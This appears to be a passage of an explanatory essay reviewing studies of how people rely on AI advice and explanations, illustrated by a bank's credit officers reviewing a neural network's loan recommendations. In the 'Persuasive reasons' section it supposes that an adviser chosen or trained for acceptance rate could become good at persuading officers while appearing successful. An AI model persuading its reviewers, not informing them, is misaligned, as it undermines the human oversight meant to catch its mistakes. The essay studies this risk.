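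An explanation can make people more likely to accept right advice but less likely to reject wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples accepted right advice more often than people who saw only which features mattered, but they rejected wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. The sizes of these effects are very uncertain, and the drop in rejecting wrong advice could be anywhere from 1% to 25%.

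People's overall accuracy can improve even if they stop catching an adviser's mistakes. If the adviser is right nine times in ten, almost anything that makes people follow it more will improve their results.

### Why a more accurate adviser may not help

Buying a more accurate network is enough to improve a bank's decisions only if people rely more on more accurate models, and they seem to do so only slightly. In a 2019 experiment by Ming Yin and colleagues, described by Buijsman, people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

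Buijsman also cites Schemmer and Kühl's experiment, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The adviser was 86% accurate, yet people who saw its advice without explanations went from 55.5% right to 53.9%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Schemmer and Kühl chose the reviews so that the adviser was right about exactly half of them, which made it less accurate on those reviews than people were on their own.

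Dell'Acqua's experiment with professional recruiters, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, was more realistic. The recruiters had to pick out job applicants who were good at maths. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he could score the recruiters' choices. Some recruiters worked alone, while the others had an AI adviser and knew roughly how accurate it was.

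| Adviser | Adviser's accuracy | Recruiters' estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% |
| Weaker | 75% | 75% |
| Stronger | 85% | 74% |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% |

The gap between 75% and 74% could easily be chance, though people often cite this study as showing that recruiters did worse with the better adviser. Recruiters with the weaker adviser did better only on a second score, which also took account of how confident they were, and that result was borderline. The evidence about effort is stronger. Recruiters working alone spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the weaker adviser spent about ten seconds more, while those with the stronger one spent no more.

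Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out a much larger loss. Recruiters who always followed the stronger adviser would have been right 85% of the time, so using their own judgment lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points. He would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. That makes sense where the reviewer knows nothing that the adviser doesn't, but a credit officer who has visited the joinery firm's workshop may have good reason to disagree with the network.

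Dell'Acqua didn't give any of the recruiters explanations, so his experiment can't show whether explanations would have led them to trust the better AI more or to keep checking its recommendations.

### What explanations add

Schemmer and Kühl tested explanations by showing half of their 199 participants which words had pushed the adviser towards "genuine" or "fake", as calculated by LIME. This group accepted 39% of right advice, against 30% for the other group, and resisted 69% of wrong advice, against 72%. The gain was only just statistically significant, and the drop in resistance could easily be due to chance. Schemmer and Kühl conclude that explanations did more than make people trust the adviser blindly, because blind trust would also have made them resist less wrong advice. They may be right, but a study this size could miss a small drop.

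Bansal and colleagues got less encouraging results in an earlier, larger study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). They recruited crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Some decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Each condition had about 100 workers, who earned more for right answers.

In the beer task, the AI system was right 84% of the time and people working alone 82%. People who saw the system's recommendation and how confident it was reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. No kind of explanation significantly improved on showing the system's confidence in any of the three tasks. In the beer and law school tasks, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the review tasks, explanations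 written by a person did no better than automatic ones.

Later research across many tasks has found similar results. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when people alone were better than the AI system, and to reduce it when the system alone was better. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites another meta-analysis, in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations did not improve it further. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews studies of explanations and concludes that they rarely help people rely on AI appropriately and sometimes make them worse at it.

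Mishra and colleagues ran an experiment with 240 people who had experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each looked at 16 German listings and judged whether the asking price was reasonable. The adviser, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, judged 75% of the listings correctly.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overruled wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
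| Decided correctly overall | 62% | 65% |

In a thousand decisions like these, people given explanations would follow about 35 more right recommendations and overrule about six fewer wrong ones than people given none. The difference of six could be due to chance. If it is real, explanations would lose a bank money whenever following a wrong recommendation cost more than six times as much as overruling a right one.

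People who always followed the adviser would have been right 75% of the time, ten points more often than those who had explanations. The explanations led people to follow the adviser slightly more often, but a bank could achieve that by telling its staff to overrule the adviser less. Reviewers are there to catch the adviser's mistakes, and explanations didn't measurably help them do that.

Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. They trusted the overall advice more when the two verdicts agreed, even though Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. When the verdicts conflicted, people's decisions hardly changed. Overall, showing the separate verdicts led people to follow right advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but to overrule wrong advice less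 often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). A bank could mislead its credit officers in the same way by showing them three scores that all come from one model.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Many of these experiments used explanations that are little help in checking the advice. If the credit officer learns that low month-end balances raised the adviser's estimate, she still can't tell whether 12% is right.

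Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) studied a task in which an explanation could expose a wrong answer. Across five experiments, 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. When the system gave only its answer in a hard maze, participants had to solve the maze themselves to check it. When the system also drew its route, they only had to see whether the line crossed a wall. In hard mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Seeing the route made little difference in easy mazes, where people could check the answer without it. People also followed wrong answers less often when they could earn more by being right.

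Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they might gain. This would explain why so many other explanations failed, because reading them took effort and didn't reveal whether the advice was right. Buijsman cites this work and a 2025 study by de Jong and colleagues as cases where explanations designed for the task reduced overreliance and improved results.

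Loan files are harder to check than mazes because the joinery firm's accounts don't show whether it will default. But the officer can still check the figures in a memo against the accounts.

People who check the evidence may also be more sceptical of an AI system than people who read its explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying less on the AI system, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. These correlations were small, and they don't show that looking at evidence makes people sceptical, since sceptical people may look at the evidence more often.

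### When the reviewer knows something the adviser doesn't

A credit officer is most useful when she knows something the adviser doesn't, such as that the joinery firm's largest customer has gone bankrupt. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing an adviser's reasoning affects how well people use such knowledge.

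The 752 participants played hiring managers. They saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience, guessed whether a formula would count the candidate as a hire, and then guessed again after seeing a language model's recommendation. For the last 20 of 40 candidates, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which had the most weight in the formula. Chen and colleagues told them that the model didn't have this rating. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a short or long version of the model's reasoning.

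| | No reasoning | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the model, last 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Everyone did better with the extra rating, but those who saw the model's reasoning gained less from it. They kept agreeing with the model too often, even though they knew it lacked the most important fact. Shortening the reasoning didn't solve this.

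The loss may be smaller than it looks in the bottom row. Seeing the model's reasoning also made people slightly more accurate with the first 20 candidates, when they and the model had the same information, so their gain may have been smaller partly because they started out more accurate. The participants also weren't real hiring managers, and they saw the personality rating only as a number on the screen. A credit officer might be less willing to disregard something she had learned herself by visiting a firm.

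Still, this experiment weakens the case for having bank officers record their own view before they see the adviser's, a popular safeguard meant to keep its answer from influencing them from the start. Chen and colleagues' participants did this, and the model's reasoning still drew them towards its answer. It might work better to ask officers what they know that the adviser doesn't and whether this changes the decision. Chen and colleagues suggest studying systems that ask people for such information before making a final recommendation.

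### Persuasive reasons

A language model can usually produce a fluent argument for either side of a question, even where a person with a weak case might struggle to find anything to say. For the law school questions, a member of Bansal's team wrote short arguments for both right and wrong answers, in the same tone. People who saw the argument for the recommended answer were more likely to answer incorrectly when the system was wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic.

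Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans. Helping people review a recommendation is a different task from persuading them, and a credit officer can check an argument against the firm's accounts. But if a bank chose or trained its adviser according to how often officers accepted its advice, it could end up with one that was good at persuading them, and the rising acceptance rate would look like success.

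People may also choose advisers for reasons that have little to do with what those advisers recommend. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people. They then showed each person three advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. The first adviser recommended what the person's values favoured but justified it with a competing value. The second appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite choice. The third matched the person's values in both its recommendation and its reasons.

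Park and colleagues asked people which adviser they would consult. The most popular, with 40% of selections, was the one that shared their values and recommended the opposite choice. This preference faded when people considered using the advisers for new tasks. The share who wanted no adviser rose from 12% for consultation to 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf.

The dilemmas had no right answers, so the study can't show that people chose badly. Someone seeking advice may reasonably prefer an adviser who shares their values but reaches a new conclusion. Still, the study suggests a risk for institutions choosing between advisers. A lending committee that values caution might pick the adviser that talks most about caution, even if that adviser recommends the riskiest loans.

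One defence against overreliance is to show the case against a recommendation as well as the case for it. Bansal and colleagues did this when their system had low confidence, and participants agreed with it less often in those cases. The participants' overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, partly because the system made some of its mistakes with high confidence. *Adjust for Trust* proposes giving supporting explanations only when a reviewer's trust is low, to make her consider advice she would otherwise dismiss. A bank would need to measure her trust from file to file and avoid using the method to wear down justified doubts.

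### From online experiments to institutions

Most people in these experiments worked alone for less than half an hour on tasks that weren't part of their jobs. A bank's officers know their field, answer for their decisions and can ask colleagues for help.

Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases with chest X-rays and asked for diagnoses. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. A standard AI system raised this by 2.9 points, or 4.4 points when it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that influenced its output. A deliberately biased system lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without highlighting and by 9.1 points with highlighting, which should have helped clinicians notice the bias. The small improvement could be due to chance.

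Management consultants had similar trouble in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 people at Boston Consulting Group. According to Buijsman, those who used GPT-4 did about 40% better on a creative product task but 23% worse on a business problem for which it lacked some of the context. A short training in how to use GPT-4 seemed to hurt performance on the business problem. Those who had the training did 29% worse, compared with 16% worse for those who used GPT-4 without it.

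Working conditions also affect how well people use AI advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) tested how people used AI advice on hotel reviews when they faced bonuses, penalties for mistakes or a time limit. Pressure sometimes improved their reliance on the advice and sometimes worsened it, and explanations could offset some of the harm. So a bank can't assume that higher stakes will make its officers more careful.

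Studies of real institutions give mixed evidence on how well people overrule algorithms. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child welfare hotline see a risk score when they decide which reports to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that when a software fault gave some reports the wrong score, staff were less likely to follow it, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Staff may have recognized the errors because they also had the caller's account and the family's records. But in a study of bail decisions by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023), about nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled its recommendations.

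Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital, where AI tools gave results without the reasoning behind them. Many radiologists became more uncertain when a tool's result differed from their own judgment. Only one department regularly used the results to reach its final judgments, and its radiologists did so by investigating how the tool's findings related to their own. This suggests that explanations might save such departments some of that work, but the researchers didn't compare these tools with ones that provided explanations. The hotline and bail studies didn't test what explanations would add either.

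### Committees, validators and appeals

An institution can also have several people review the same advice. Suppose each member of a three-person committee follows right advice 70% of the time and overrules wrong advice 40% of the time, roughly as people did in the used-car experiment. If they judge independently and vote, the majority will follow right advice 78% of the time but overrule wrong advice 35% of the time, so the committee will catch less bad advice than a single member would.

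Discussion could change that, because one member who spots a mistake can point it out to the other two. Reasons help if they give her something specific to point to, such as a debt figure that doesn't match the accounts. But if all three have read the same persuasive memo, they may have missed the same mistake. The committee could ask one member to judge the file without seeing the memo.

The bank's credit officers use explanations to spot mistakes in each file as it arrives, while its validator uses them to look for general faults in the network. If explanations help him find one, such as the network's use of file reference numbers, the bank can correct it for every applicant. A study that finds no benefit for people judging 16 car prices provides very little evidence about this use.

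Appeals are another way to catch mistakes. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 refusals are based on a wrong debt figure, and the credit officers miss all of them with or without explanations. An experiment on officers would find that explanations made no difference. But if the refusal letters name debts as the main reason and half of the 20 owners notice the error and appeal, the bank could correct ten refusals. This works only if the letters give the real reasons and somebody reads the appeals with an open mind.

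A bank could measure some of these effects itself. It might take 300 old loans whose outcomes it knows, reverse the adviser's recommendation on 60 of them, and have half of its officers judge the files with the adviser's reasons and half without. It would then compare how often each group followed the right recommendations and overruled the wrong ones. The officers would know that no real money was at stake, and the files would include only firms that had received loans. But unlike the experiments with mazes and beer reviews, this test would use the bank's own officers, files and adviser.
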